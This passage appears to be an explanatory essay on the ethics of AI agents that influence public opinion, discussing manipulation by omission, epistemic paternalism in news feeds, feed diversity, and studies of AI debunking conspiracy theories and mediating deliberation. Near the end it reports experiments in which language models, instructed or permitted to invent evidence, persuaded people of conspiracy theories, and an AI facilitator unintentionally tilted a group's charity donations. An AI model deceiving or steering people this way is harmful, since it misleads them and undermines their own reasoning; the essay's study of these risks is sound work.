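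Tarsney's remedies would help with this, because they add information instead of banning posts. Separate AI systems would attach missing context to AI-generated statements. Laws or norms could also require publishers to disclose which model wrote a text, the prompt they gave it and its full unedited output. Testing a system directly against people's informed judgements would be much slower. Tarsney estimates that testing even one model would take thousands of hours of human work.

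### Anna, Bob and the missing facts

A news channel can report nothing but real crimes by members of one group and leave its viewers with a false idea of how criminal the group is. The people who choose the stories may know this. It is harder to judge people who leave out facts to lead others to a conclusion they themselves sincerely believe.

Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, imagines Anna and Bob discussing abortion. Anna is strongly pro-choice. She knows some facts about fetal development that Bob would probably take as a reason for caution. She thinks he would be wrong to do so, and therefore doesn't mention them. Everything she does say is true and relevant, and Bob has agreed to the discussion. Breakey calls this rational manipulation, which occurs when:

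- the speaker aims to persuade someone of a conclusion;
- the speaker believes that the conclusion is true and justified;
- the speaker knows of true information that the listener might count against it;
- the speaker deliberately leaves this out for fear that it will mislead the listener;
- the listener has no compelling reason to expect the omission.

Breakey thinks Anna wrongs Bob in several ways. She acts without his consent, since her tactic would fail if he knew about it. She treats his reasoning as something to manage, when she could have given him the facts and explained why she thinks they don't matter. She weakens his control over any decision he bases on the belief. Even if Anna is right about abortion, Bob now has a belief that he can't defend against the facts she left out, and he will trust her less if he discovers them. If she is wrong, she has lost a chance to be corrected.

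Anna could reply that Bob is responsible for his own beliefs and can do his own research. Breakey answers that Bob doesn't know there is anything to look for. Anna could also argue that it is important to get people to believe the truth. Breakey regards rational manipulation as a special case of epistemic paternalism and accepts that excuse only in rare emergencies, as with other violations of a person's rights.

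Leaving something out is not always rational manipulation. A speaker may have too little time to cover everything, or the listener may already know the missing facts. People also expect salespeople and politicians to argue for one side, so an openly partisan campaign could send residents only favourable arguments without wronging them in this way. The campaign agent can't use this defence, because it has hidden the fact that a campaign is speaking. Using invented neighbours not only deceives residents about who is speaking but also removes their reason to wonder what was left out.

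### What selected truths do to a listener

Suppose there are ten relevant points about the housing plan, four in favour and six against. All are true, independent and equally strong, so that each point in favour doubles the odds that the plan is good for the city and each point against halves them. A newcomer to the city starts at even odds, or 50%. After hearing all ten points, they would put the odds at 16 to 64, a 20% chance that the plan is good. After hearing only the four in favour, they would put the odds at 16 to 1, or 94%. They would have heard nothing false and reasoned correctly, yet they would be 74 percentage points from the informed answer, compared with 30 before they heard anything.

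Now suppose the newcomer knows that the posts come from a campaign, that a campaign would use every favourable point it had, and that there are ten points in all. They can infer that the other six are unfavourable and return to 20% without hearing them. Real readers can't count missing arguments this precisely, but they can be suspicious, and they have less reason to be if they think the posts come from ordinary neighbours.

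The same four posts wouldn't mislead an opponent who already knew the six points against the plan. They would raise that person's confidence from below 2% to 20%, which is the informed answer. So whether a selection of truths misleads someone depends on what they already know. The table shows how confident different residents would be that the plan is good after each agent had finished sending its points. The newcomer is assumed never to have posted, so the company's software can't guess their side and sends them nothing.

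| Resident | Already knows | At the start | Campaign | One-sided | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | Nothing | 50% | 94% | 50% | 50% |
| Opponent | Six points against | 2% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Supporter | Four points for | 94% | 94% | 94% | 20% |

Real people also weigh evidence less well than these residents do. *Wrongful rational persuasion online* (Mitchell and Douglas, 2024) cites an experiment by van der Linden and colleagues in which some participants read that 97% of climate experts accept human-caused climate change. This had no net effect on their estimates of the scientific consensus when they also read about a petition of doubters signed by 31,000 supposed scientists. The petition sounded impressive but was much weaker evidence than the agreement among climate experts.

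### Choosing the audience

Mitchell and Douglas argue that even rational persuasion, which they deliberately define narrowly, can be wrong. The persuader must intend to change someone's attitude and do so only by explicitly giving genuine reasons, and the listener must change their mind because of those reasons. Someone could meet these conditions and still use only true evidence, such as a shop's usual hours and the sign in its window, to convince a person that the shop is open when it is closed. A near-stranger could also press sound but unwanted advice about an abortion on someone who has not yet had time to think.

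Mitchell and Douglas take their example most relevant to the one-sided agent from the philosopher Claudia Mills. A politician promises jobs to conservative workers without mentioning support for gay rights, then talks about gay rights to a gay and lesbian group without mentioning planned cuts to AIDS research. Mills finds this acceptable, since nobody can cover every policy in every speech. Mitchell and Douglas reply that the politician is leaving out whatever would lose votes, not running short of time. Each audience may wrongly conclude that the omitted subject holds nothing important for them. Online, a campaigner can also start with a message instead of an audience, and find the people most likely to respond to it.

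The one-sided agent chooses its audience in the same way. But unlike the politician's listeners, opponents of the plan already know the case against it, and the agent gives them the other side, which they were missing. By Breakey's standard, the agent does not manipulate them by leaving out what they already know. In the table, they end up with exactly the views they would have held with full information.

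Suppose the city has equal numbers of supporters and opponents and no newcomers. Their average confidence that the plan is good rises from 48% to 57%, even though everyone would say 20% if they knew all ten points. By telling half the residents the truth, the company has moved the city as a whole further from its informed view. If the stronger case had been for the plan, the same targeting could have moved the city closer to that view.

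It is hard to name anyone the one-sided agent has manipulated. The agent left opponents better informed. Supporters still hold a belief they would have given up if they had heard the other side, but the agent never spoke to them, and leaving people uninformed is not normally manipulation. If the company did wrong by targeting opponents, it must be because of what it owes to all its users or to a city that is about to vote.

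## May people be shown opposing views without being asked?

On most accounts, the two-sided agent doesn't manipulate anyone, but it does override residents' choices about whom to follow on the network by adding posts from a side that many of them left out. The company doesn't ask first, because the residents who would refuse may be the ones it most wants to reach. Philosophers call this epistemic paternalism, which means acting to improve what people know or how they reason, regardless of what they seem to want.

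### From the jury room to the news feed

Alvin Goldman introduced the idea of epistemic paternalism in 1991. He argued that people who control the evidence on a question sometimes shouldn't give all of it to the person trying to answer it. For example, judges keep some relevant evidence from jurors, such as a defendant's earlier crimes, because jurors tend to misjudge it and would reach the right verdict less often if they heard it. Jackson recounts in *What's Epistemic about Epistemic Paternalism?* that Goldman found the same practice in schools, where health classes don't give equal time to drug pushers, and in advertising rules.

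These cases all involve withholding evidence, while the two-sided agent supplies it. Jackson argues that supplying unwanted evidence can also be paternalistic, as when a doctor tells patients about a condition they had asked not to hear about. Changing the order in which people receive evidence can be paternalistic too, because the order can affect what they conclude. On this view, a company that ranked a feed for its readers' own epistemic good could be acting paternalistically even if it didn't add or remove anything.

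Ahlstrom-Vij (2013), in *Epistemic Paternalism*, gives a reason not to wait for people to volunteer: they are biased reasoners who also overrate their own reasoning, so they see why others should take advice but not why they should. An opponent of the housing plan might agree that other residents would benefit from hearing both sides, but feel sure of having already heard them. If residents had to request the agent, it might mostly reach the people who needed it least.

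Ahlstrom-Vij doesn't think this justifies every interference. Whoever interferes bears the burden of proof, and the moral and practical reasons must not count against what the epistemic reasons support. Ahlstrom-Vij also counts people as epistemically better off only if they improve in some respect, on a question that interests them, without getting worse in any other respect. The housing company would struggle to meet the burden of proof, since researchers have hardly tested whether exposure teaches people to state the other side's argument.

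This idea of being better off also doesn't distinguish between the company's two agents. In the earlier example with ten points about the plan, the one-sided agent left nobody worse informed but moved the city's average further from the informed answer, a problem we can't see if we check people one at a time.

### Click-Gap and the reasonable-rejection test

Castro, Pham and Rubel (2020), in *Epistemic Paternalism Online*, argue that epistemic paternalism should be a permanent feature of the internet. Their main example is Click-Gap, a change Facebook made to its feed ranking in April 2019. Facebook compared how many clicks a website got from Facebook with how many it got from the rest of the internet, and showed links lower in people's feeds if the site got disproportionately many from Facebook. Many readers of an established newspaper go to it directly, while a site built to spread false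 stories on Facebook may have few readers elsewhere. The software didn't assess whether an article was true, so it could also demote an honest small publication that relied on Facebook for readers.

In their account, an act is epistemically paternalistic if it meets two conditions:

- **Insensitivity:** the paternalist acts regardless of what they believe the other person wishes.
- **Expected epistemic improvement:** the paternalist acts just because they judge that it might or will make the other person epistemically better off.

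The three philosophers reject the older view that paternalism must interfere with someone's liberty or autonomy. In their example, Molly's friend Ray is a distracted cook with no smoke alarm. Molly knows he would refuse if she offered to buy him one, so she buys it without asking and gives it to him. Ray is free to leave it in its box, but Molly has still acted paternalistically. Click-Gap also seems paternalistic, because Facebook said it wanted users to be better informed and did not let them turn the change off. The two-sided agent is a less clear case, because it ignores residents' wishes at first but stops as soon as they mute it.

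Calling something paternalistic doesn't settle whether it is wrong. Castro and colleagues judge that by whether anyone affected could reasonably reject the way they are treated, a test inspired by the philosopher Thomas Scanlon. The answer depends on how much the treatment harms people, whether it respects them as persons, and how strong the reasons for it are.

They apply the test to two decisions by Facebook. In 2018 the company cut off outside apps' access to data about users' events until those apps met stricter requirements. This inconvenienced users and developers but protected other people's private information, so nobody had good grounds to reject it. In a 2012 experiment on 689,003 users, Facebook secretly filtered positive or negative posts from some users' feeds to see whether emotions spread. Those users could reasonably reject the experiment because Facebook used them mainly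 out of curiosity and gave them no chance to refuse.

They argue that Click-Gap passes. Readers can still follow and post what they like. If the change affects their beliefs about vaccines, it does so by keeping bad information from looking more credible than it is. Most people want accurate beliefs and would endorse that result. Publishers of false stories lose some reach, but they can promote their work in other ways, and their interest in spreading misinformation is weak compared with other people's interest in avoiding measles.

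The campaign agent fails this test for much the same reason as the emotion experiment, because the group secretly tests messages on residents to see which ones work. The one-sided agent is harder to judge. An opponent of the plan might not object to the posts themselves, only to supporters getting none. Castro and colleagues don't say how to weigh a complaint about unequal treatment, although they acknowledge leaving out considerations of justice and special relationships.

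### The opposing-viewpoint button and the power to ban

Click-Gap might help someone in a bubble, but it would probably do little in an echo chamber. The same three philosophers later considered stronger measures, using the example of a Reddit forum for "incels", people who have trouble finding romantic partners. Reddit closed the forum in 2017 for encouraging violence. According to a petition against the forum, its moderators had been banning users who objected to hate speech. Moderators of a similar forum reportedly banned women on sight.

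The journalist Geoffrey Fowler proposed an opposing-viewpoint button for Facebook, which users could press to replace the conservative views in their feed with liberal ones, or the reverse. A Reddit forum could instead link to a statement by its critics, or to a place where the two sides could talk. The philosophers think members could not reasonably reject such a link, since nobody would have to click it and anyone who changed their mind would do so by considering reasons. But they expect that few members would use it and that those it persuaded would probably leave, so the forum itself would hardly change.

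The other measure limits moderators' power to ban. Moderators could not exclude people for belonging to a legally protected group, such as women, and would have to say so openly if they excluded ideological opponents. Users could appeal bans. Moderators would lose some freedom, but the philosophers reply that moderators' freedom to ban people limits those people's freedom to take part.

This reply leaves out people's interest in talking among themselves. A support forum for women with violent partners may have good reason to exclude men, but a strict version of the rule would forbid this. The requirement to be open about exclusions is easier to defend. A residents' group could still admit only opponents of the housing plan, and newcomers would know why they met no supporters there.

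The button does little to justify the two-sided agent, because readers choose to press the button, while the agent puts posts in their feeds unasked. To defend doing that, the company needs an argument more like the one for Click-Gap.

### Do people want accurate beliefs?

The argument for Click-Gap assumes that users want their beliefs to be true. Castro and colleagues admit that some users may want to oppose vaccines whatever the truth is, but they reply that such a light intervention wouldn't change those users' minds. That may show that the intervention doesn't violate their autonomy, but it is a strange way to justify the intervention, because the reply holds only if the intervention fails to change their views.

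People can also want accurate beliefs on some subjects but not others. Simpson (2022), in *Norms of Inquiry, Student-Led Learning, and Epistemic Paternalism*, points out that Goldman and Ahlstrom-Vij themselves hold that the benefit of a true belief depends on whether the person is interested in the question. People's interests change as they learn. Simpson imagines someone at a library who seems to help a beginner by hiding an unreliable book on the Vietnam War. The book might have been a good introduction to a related subject that the beginner would have found more interesting.

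People's attention is also limited, and taking in new information leaves less of it for remembering and thinking through what they already know. A resident who has studied the housing plan for three months may sensibly prefer to read about football. Simpson accepts paternalism in trials, where the question is fixed in advance, but doubts that it should extend to the general public. Consulting people is usually better. The two-sided agent could do this by asking residents what they want to know about the plan instead of deciding for them.

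There is some evidence that people want variety. *Exposure diversity as a design principle for recommender systems* (Helberger, Karppinen and D'Acunto, 2018) cites a representative survey of 1,400 people in the Netherlands, most of whom valued being broadly informed. Respondents expected this from public broadcasters and online news, but less so from social media. A social network therefore can't assume that its users came to see both sides of a dispute.

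In *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, Bullock asks why accurate beliefs are good for people. If they are good because they improve well-being, a paternalist should sometimes promote false beliefs, such as exaggerated fears that keep people from trying drugs. If accuracy is valuable apart from well-being, Bullock finds it implausible that this value alone could justify interfering with a competent adult.

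The company could answer that it is mainly concerned with other people affected by a resident's vote, such as renters, just as a juror's beliefs affect the defendant. Jackson notes that judges control evidence largely to convict the guilty and free the innocent, not to improve jurors' minds. Concern for others seems a better reason for the two-sided agent than paternalism, but it makes the company's authority harder to explain. Jurors accept a role with known rules, and higher courts can correct a judge, but nobody appointed the company to oversee the city's vote.

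### From demoting false news to promoting rival opinions

Even if the argument works for Click-Gap, it doesn't carry over directly to the two-sided agent. Facebook could assume that hardly anyone wants to be fooled. But a supporter of the housing plan who avoids arguments against it isn't necessarily being fooled, and those arguments don't necessarily correct a mistake. A poorly informed vote on apartment buildings is also a less urgent reason to interfere than an outbreak of measles. And each post the agent adds pushes down something the resident chose.

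In one respect, however, promoting a view is easier to defend than demoting one. Joshi argues in *The Censor's Burden* that justified censorship requires even stronger grounds than knowledge. Demotion is milder than censorship, but it also relies on a judgement that something is bad enough to hide. To promote a view, a company only has to judge that the view deserves consideration. If it promotes a weak argument, residents can see and criticise it, but if it wrongly demotes a strong one, they may never find out.

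The reasons for the two-sided agent are therefore weaker than those for Click-Gap, but some of the objections to it are weaker too. If it added one or two posts a week and the mute button worked, it is hard to see how a resident could reasonably reject it. If it took up a third of their feed, they would have a much stronger complaint.

### Who should decide?

In *Click-Gap, paternalism, and tech giants' relationships with their users*, Donohue (2023) accepts Click-Gap but objects to a paternalistic relationship between companies and users. Such a relationship may suit a parent and child, but a company that makes money from its users is not their caregiver.

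Donohue also doubts that Click-Gap meets either of the two conditions. Facebook probably had commercial motives, so it did not act *just because* users would be better informed, and its research suggested that users wanted the change. The conditions are also odd because a company could avoid the charge of paternalism by no longer caring whether its users were well informed, when we should want it to care.

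Donohue thinks the important question is who has the right to make a decision. A mother can make her son wear a coat in freezing weather, but if she also dictates its colour, she is deciding something that should be up to him. The decisions that people are entitled to make for themselves form what Donohue calls their sphere of legitimate agency. Restricting someone's access to diverse views might wrongly intrude on this sphere, even if those views were false and the person ended up with more accurate beliefs.

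Donohue thinks control over a large network's feed belongs partly to the company, partly to its users and partly to society, because the feed influences what a whole society believes, people can't easily get the same connections elsewhere, and users helped build the network. Users don't have a strict right to opt out of every change, since there is no natural default ranking and opting out could defeat a measure against misinformation. But they should have a say in how the feed works, perhaps through elected officials or regulators.

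This is a serious objection to the two-sided agent, because muting it gives residents no say in what it sends to everyone else. But public control also has risks. If most of the city's residents favoured the plan, they could vote to turn the two-sided agent into the one-sided agent. Legislators have been cautious about this sort of power. Helberger and colleagues report that in 2013 a British House of Lords committee concluded that policy should encourage diversity in what the media supply, not in what people consume.

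Helberger and colleagues are more favourable to software that openly encourages varied reading, but they reject hidden manipulation even when it is meant to increase diversity. They suggest that people should be able to undo changes to default settings, choose between ranking methods and complain. These safeguards would give each resident more control, but someone would still have to decide which views the software counted as diverse.

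### Three theories of a diverse feed

Bengani, Stray and Thorburn (2023) write in *What is Media Diversity and Do Recommender Systems Have It?* that working recommender systems typically include software that diversifies their suggestions. Companies might do this only to keep people from getting bored. Helberger and colleagues argue that diversity is a means to an end, so designers have to know its purpose, which differs between theories of democracy.

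Suppose a homeowner opposes the plan but mostly uses the network to read about football. The table shows how someone might fill the same ten places in the homeowner's feed under a liberal, a deliberative and a critical theory. The numbers are invented because Helberger and colleagues propose principles and possible measures, not quotas.

| Posts in the feed | Liberal | Deliberative | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
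| Homeowners' arguments against the plan | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Arguments for the plan | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Exchanges between the two sides | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Views that both sides usually ignore | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Football and other chosen subjects | 7 | 1 | 2 |

A liberal theory values diversity because it gives people more choice. Under this theory, a homeowner who likes football would get a feed that is mostly football, but the feed would also show other options and have a setting for requesting more about housing. The network could measure success by users' satisfaction, what they click on and how much they use the settings. The feed would not have failed if the homeowner saw the other options and ignored them.

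In a deliberative theory, diversity matters because citizens need to understand each other and reason together. The homeowner would therefore see the case for each side and some exchanges in which people answer one another. The network could measure how often users engage with opposing views or form connections across political lines. The two-sided agent fits this theory best because its target is users' ability to state the other side's argument fairly.

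According to a critical theory, which Helberger and colleagues call adversarial, public debate already favours powerful groups, so balancing the two loudest sides preserves that advantage. Six posts therefore go to people both sides ignore, such as tenants who expect a developer to demolish their building. Designers who follow this theory deliberately give up neutrality. They might measure the visibility of minority views, participation in politics and even political change. Measuring success by political change comes close to steering, and would be steering if the designers had chosen which change they wanted.

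Helberger and colleagues allow different theories for different services. They expect commercial companies to favour the liberal theory and suggest that public broadcasters and other non-profit media could do more of the adversarial work. The housing company can therefore take no side on apartment buildings and still favour one view of democracy. A tenant could object that the network isn't offering diversity when it shows two well-funded campaigns arguing with each other.

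### Views that are neither left nor right

Researchers' measures often have a similar limitation. *The Assumptions Built into (Research on) News Recommender Systems* (2023) summarises a review by Jannie Møller Hartley and Elisabetta Petrucci of 32 articles on diversity in news recommendations. The articles mostly measured diversity across subjects or political ideologies.

One common measure of a feed's diversity, the average distance between every pair of posts, can fall when the feed gains a third position. For example, a feed might have three posts against the plan, scored −1, and three for it, scored +1. Of the 15 pairs, nine contain one post from each side and are 2 apart, so the average distance is 18/15, or 1.2. If a proposal to allow duplexes but not apartment buildings, scored 0, replaces one post for the plan, the total distance falls to 17 and the average to 1.13.

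No set of six posts on this scale scores higher than three at each extreme, so software that maximised the score would remove every compromise. The scale also does not distinguish between people who vote the same way for different reasons. A homeowner worried about parking and a tenants' group that wants public housing instead would both be placed at −1, so replacing one with the other would not change the set's score.

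### False balance

Giving two sides equal space can also mislead people about the evidence, a problem called false balance. In the earlier example, there were four points for the plan and six against, all equally strong. Someone who began at 50% and heard one point from each side would stay at 50%. If a feed reflected the balance of evidence and showed them two points for and three against, the odds would be 4 to 8 and their confidence would fall to 33%, which is closer to the informed answer of 20%.

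To give each view space in proportion to the strength of its case, the company would have to decide how strong each case is, and so judge part of the dispute that it says it only wants people to understand. Giving the views equal space avoids that judgement but risks making a weak case look as good as a strong one.

The company can partly avoid this problem by treating factual and moral questions differently. Whether new apartments lower rents is a factual question, so posts about it should reflect the research, including its uncertainty. Whether lower rents matter more than keeping a street as it is depends on values, and evidence cannot settle how much space each answer deserves. Many posts will mix the two, so the company could show a resident's moral case against the plan and add a correction to its claim about rents.

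### A right to be an exception to predictions

Viganò argues that a recommender system that predicts what people will like from their past choices violates a *right to an open present* if it offers no variety. People's present choices affect their future selves, who can't influence those choices in return, so each future self needs some protection for the freedom to pursue different aims. Viganò adapts this from the philosopher Joel Feinberg's view that parents should not close off opportunities their children will need as adults. This defense of diversity doesn't rely on a theory of democracy or on whether people enjoy diversity.

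Other systems predict what people will like from the choices of similar people. Viganò argues that if these systems don't vary their recommendations, they violate a *right to be treated as an individual*, because people can choose differently from the groups they belong to. Viganò combines the two rights into a right to be an exception to predictions. Under this right, a system should not base its recommendations only on someone's own past or on their group. Stronger reasons can override the right, and a system may have little other information about a new user.

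One might object that adding variety in the name of autonomy is hidden paternalism. Viganò replies that every selection of options influences people, so no system can offer a neutral one, and that people remain free to ignore the unfamiliar items. This is a good reply to someone who thinks the existing feed is neutral, but it leaves open which unfamiliar items to add. A post about beekeeping might satisfy the right as well as an argument for the housing plan would. It is also unclear why variety has to appear in the feed, since giving people an easy way to find it might protect their future choices just as well.

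The two-sided agent only partly fits this right. It shows residents something outside their usual reading, but it chooses the posts by predicting which side each resident is on. Someone who opposes the plan because it contains no public housing would get the same reply as a homeowner worried about parking. With the one-sided agent, supporters of the plan may have the stronger complaint. If their feeds otherwise contain only agreement, the company has recognised that opponents might change their minds but has not treated supporters the same way.

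## Is steering people towards truth or agreement an exception?

The two-sided agent leaves residents to draw their own conclusions. Other AI agents aim for an outcome that many people would welcome, such as fewer people believing a false rumour or neighbours finding something they can all accept. An operator who picks such an outcome in advance is still steering, as defined here. The question is whether a welcome outcome makes the steering acceptable.

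### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each described the theory and the evidence for it, then rated their belief from 0 to 100. The researchers gave all this to GPT-4 Turbo and told it to persuade the person that the theory was unsupported. The conversation had three rounds and took about eight minutes. A control group talked to the same model about something else, such as whether cats are better than dogs.

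Belief in the theory fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in one experiment and 12.3 points more in another, or about a fifth of its starting level. In the first experiment, 27.4% of those who had discussed their theory ended below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. The effect had not faded two months later, whereas most of the effect of the political conversations described earlier had.

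If any steering is acceptable, this looks like a good candidate. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, and it responded to the evidence that had convinced them. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 sampled claims the AI made as true and the other as misleading. People who named a real conspiracy, such as the CIA's MK Ultra experiments, showed no significant drop in belief, though they made up only 1.2% of cases.

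The conversations also made people more willing to ignore or unfollow accounts that promoted the theory. That may slow a rumour, but it also narrows what those people will see. The measure does not distinguish between ignoring a source because its claims turned out to be wrong, which is reasonable, and learning to ignore everyone who holds a certain view, which is how an echo chamber works.

### The same method in reverse

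In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked whether the method works only when the AI argues for the truth. Participants chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and GPT-4o argued for or against it. The table shows the average change in belief in three experiments and how many of the model's checkable claims were false when it argued for the theory.

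| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for | Arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

In the first two experiments, the model was about as effective at misleading people as at correcting them. People who heard it promote the theory did not notice anything wrong. They rated its arguments as stronger, found it more collaborative, and trusted AI more afterwards than people who heard it debunk the theory.

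A second conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the damage, and belief fell below where it had started. In a fourth experiment, which asked people to draft social media posts, debunking changed what they were willing to share much more than promotion did. But an operator who wanted to mislead people would not arrange a second conversation to correct the false claims.

These results weaken the argument that truth justifies the method. Someone who sincerely believes that the moon landing was faked could give a model the same instruction as the researchers, with the sides swapped, and defend it in the same words. The listener would have a similar conversation and change their mind by a similar amount. So an operator's confidence in being right is not enough to justify the method, which also has to work better for true conclusions than for false ones.

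The instruction to be accurate cut the model's success at promoting conspiracy theories by about two thirds and had little effect on its success at debunking them. In about 15% of conversations, the model failed to argue for the theory as instructed, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in those conversations.

Requiring only accuracy still left an average rise of 4.6 points. The model could emphasise suggestive facts and leave out their context, much as the campaign agent could mislead a newcomer with four true points out of ten. Checking each claim would not catch this, because the problem is which facts the model includes and which it leaves out.

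Safeguards also depend on who built the model. In the fourth experiment, the researchers gave four models explicit permission to invent evidence. When told to promote a theory, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in it by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against it, and belief fell by 14 points.

An operator who cared about truth could go further and ask the model to help someone weigh the evidence for and against their theory, without telling it which conclusion to argue for. If the theory is as weak as the operator thinks, the person's belief in it should still fall. None of these experiments tried this, so it may be less effective than debunking. But it would be easier to defend, because a mistaken operator would do less harm.

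### When nobody knows the truth yet

Old conspiracy theories have been investigated for decades, but new ones appear before the facts are known. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested debunking conversations within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. In both cases, participants' belief in the theory they had described ended up about 7 points lower than in a control group. The conversations also did better than a list of the known facts.

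The later effects were mixed. Two months after the first experiment, people who had the debunking conversation were less likely to suspect that the truth about a second attempt on Trump's life would stay hidden. The Kirk experiment had no such effect on beliefs about a later church shooting, although belief in conspiracy theories in general was about 3 points lower.

Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, so the model relied less on evidence than it did with older conspiracy theories. It more often urged caution, asked people what would change their minds and recommended reliable sources. This seems fair, since lack of evidence is a good reason not to be confident of a plot. But the conversations also reduced belief in "hidden or undisclosed factors" behind the attempt by 7.6 points. The gunman's motive was still unknown, so it is unclear whether this moved people towards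 the truth.

In the Kirk conversations, the model put more emphasis on the harm that conspiracy theories do, for example that unfounded theories disrespect victims and their families. That may be a reason not to repeat a theory in public, but it has no bearing on whether the theory is true. If this argument lowers belief, it does so by making the belief embarrassing, which is closer to pressure than to rational persuasion. An operator who defends debunking as a service to truth should leave such appeals out.

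### A machine that drafts agreement

Agreement is a different goal from truth, because people can agree on something that isn't true. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe an AI mediator that Google DeepMind built and tested on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. They call it the Habermas Machine, after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people will come to agree if they deliberate rationally under ideal conditions.

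About five people each privately write a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts from each person's paragraph how that person would rank them. The software runs a simulated election using these predicted rankings. The participants then rank the leading drafts themselves and privately criticise the winner. Finally, they receive revised versions to rank.

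Suppose five residents discuss the housing plan and the drafts are:

- **A:** allow apartments on every street.
- **B:** allow them near bus routes once the schools have money to expand.
- **C:** keep the present rules.

Suppose five people rank three drafts. Two firm supporters rank them A, B, C, two opponents rank them C, B, A, and a mild supporter ranks them B, A, C. B beats each of the other drafts by three votes to two, so it wins under the Schulze method, one of the voting rules suited to the machine. If the mild supporter ranked A first instead, A would beat each of the others by three to two, and the opponents could not prevent this by changing their rankings. Under this rule, a compromise wins when the person in the middle wants one, and otherwise a united majority gets its way.

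Minorities fared better than that in the real statements. Tessler and colleagues estimated that minority opinions, held by 29% of a group on average, had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, although the mediators were trained amateurs.

The groups also became less divided, as the gap between the shares of members on each side of an issue grew by about 8 percentage points on average. One person switching sides in a group of five changes this gap by 40 points, so the effect equals one such switch in every five discussions. When other groups only read and rated each other's opinions, the gap didn't change. This is more evidence that exposure alone does little to change people's opinions, and that mediation changes them more than the two-sided agent's posts do.

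### Tilting the result

A mediator that can change people's views can also push them in a particular direction. In a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the country, Tessler and colleagues found some evidence of a consistent shift on five of nine questions. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter rose from 39% to 51%. Good arguments may explain these shifts. The researchers checked whether groups whose statements leaned towards one side moved more in that direction, and found no significant relationship. But that test could miss a lean shared by every group's statement, and Tsirtsis and colleagues found directional biases even when language models were only improving people's posts.

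A later trial at Google DeepMind showed more directly that AI facilitators can tilt a group's decision. In Parisi, Thain and colleagues' *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three had five minutes to discuss how to divide real money among three charities. In the main experiment, with 675 people, AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, which was already high. But they did change how the money was divided, and the Global Fund for Women's share was 5.5 percentage points lower with one facilitator and 3.8 points lower with another than in groups without a facilitator.

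Nobody had told the facilitators to favour any charity. The transcripts suggest that they repeated unusual proposals while summing up, which made those proposals look more official. The researchers had not designed the experiment to measure this, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Nobody chose the result, so this isn't steering by the definition used here, but the charity still lost money.

Participants still preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive, but the number of turns each person took was no more equal than before. In groups with the summarising facilitator, the AI wrote 186 words per discussion, while the three people together wrote 128. Feeling heard has some value, but it is poor evidence that a mediator was fair.

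### Flattening disagreement

Several critics object to agreement itself as a goal. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), the philosopher Alessandro Volpe points out that Habermas never argued for organising deliberation around consensus. In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, complains that people have a secondary role in the process. They never speak to one another, and the software finds wording that everyone can accept.

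Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* takes the objection further, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. It argues that if values really conflict, no statement can reconcile them, and democracy should let people who lose a decision keep arguing. An AI system has to optimise for something, and one that optimises for consensus treats the remaining disagreement as a failure.

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), which analyses the Habermas Machine, argues that common ground can mean a statement of the form "we agree on this and disagree on that", which people accept as a basis for further discussion. It also says that the machine should produce proposals, not binding decisions. These are reasonable aims, but the software rewards expected approval, and an honest account of a bitter disagreement may be less popular than a pleasant sentence. The paper also warns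 that optimising for approval in large groups could produce "short, bland statements".

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. They had AI agents negotiate on behalf of simulated people. When the agents wrote policy statements, every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because they already agreed. Real disagreement appeared only when they had to divide a fixed budget among four priorities. People can all endorse good schools and affordable homes when they don't have to choose which to fund. In the budget discussions, agents told to be less cooperative or to write longer messages also had more influence on the outcome, so a fair procedure can still favor the most stubborn representative.

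To include more people, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* suggests seating 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among groups of tables. This makes each step easier to check, but the seating can affect which concerns reach the next round. Suppose 100 of the residents are tenants who fear eviction, with one at each table. If every table's statement leaves out its single tenant's concern, a worry shared by a tenth of the residents will be missing from the next round. If the tenants sat together at ten tables instead, those ten statements would probably include it.

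### Agreement between usual opponents

Bridging also aims for agreement, but it selects from what people have already written instead of drafting a joint statement. The best-known example is Community Notes on X. Volunteers write notes that add context to posts, and other volunteers rate whether the notes are helpful. A note becomes visible to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

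The software does not ask about party. It infers each rater's viewpoint from past ratings, then separates a note's general appeal from its appeal to one side. Leaving out some details, it predicts a rating like this:

rating = shared appeal + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

Suppose 900 supporters of the housing plan, with a viewpoint of +1, and 100 opponents, with a viewpoint of −1, rate three notes. With just two viewpoints, a note's shared appeal is the average of the two sides' approval rates, and its slant is half the difference between them.

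| Note | Supporters | Opponents | All raters | Shared appeal | Slant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
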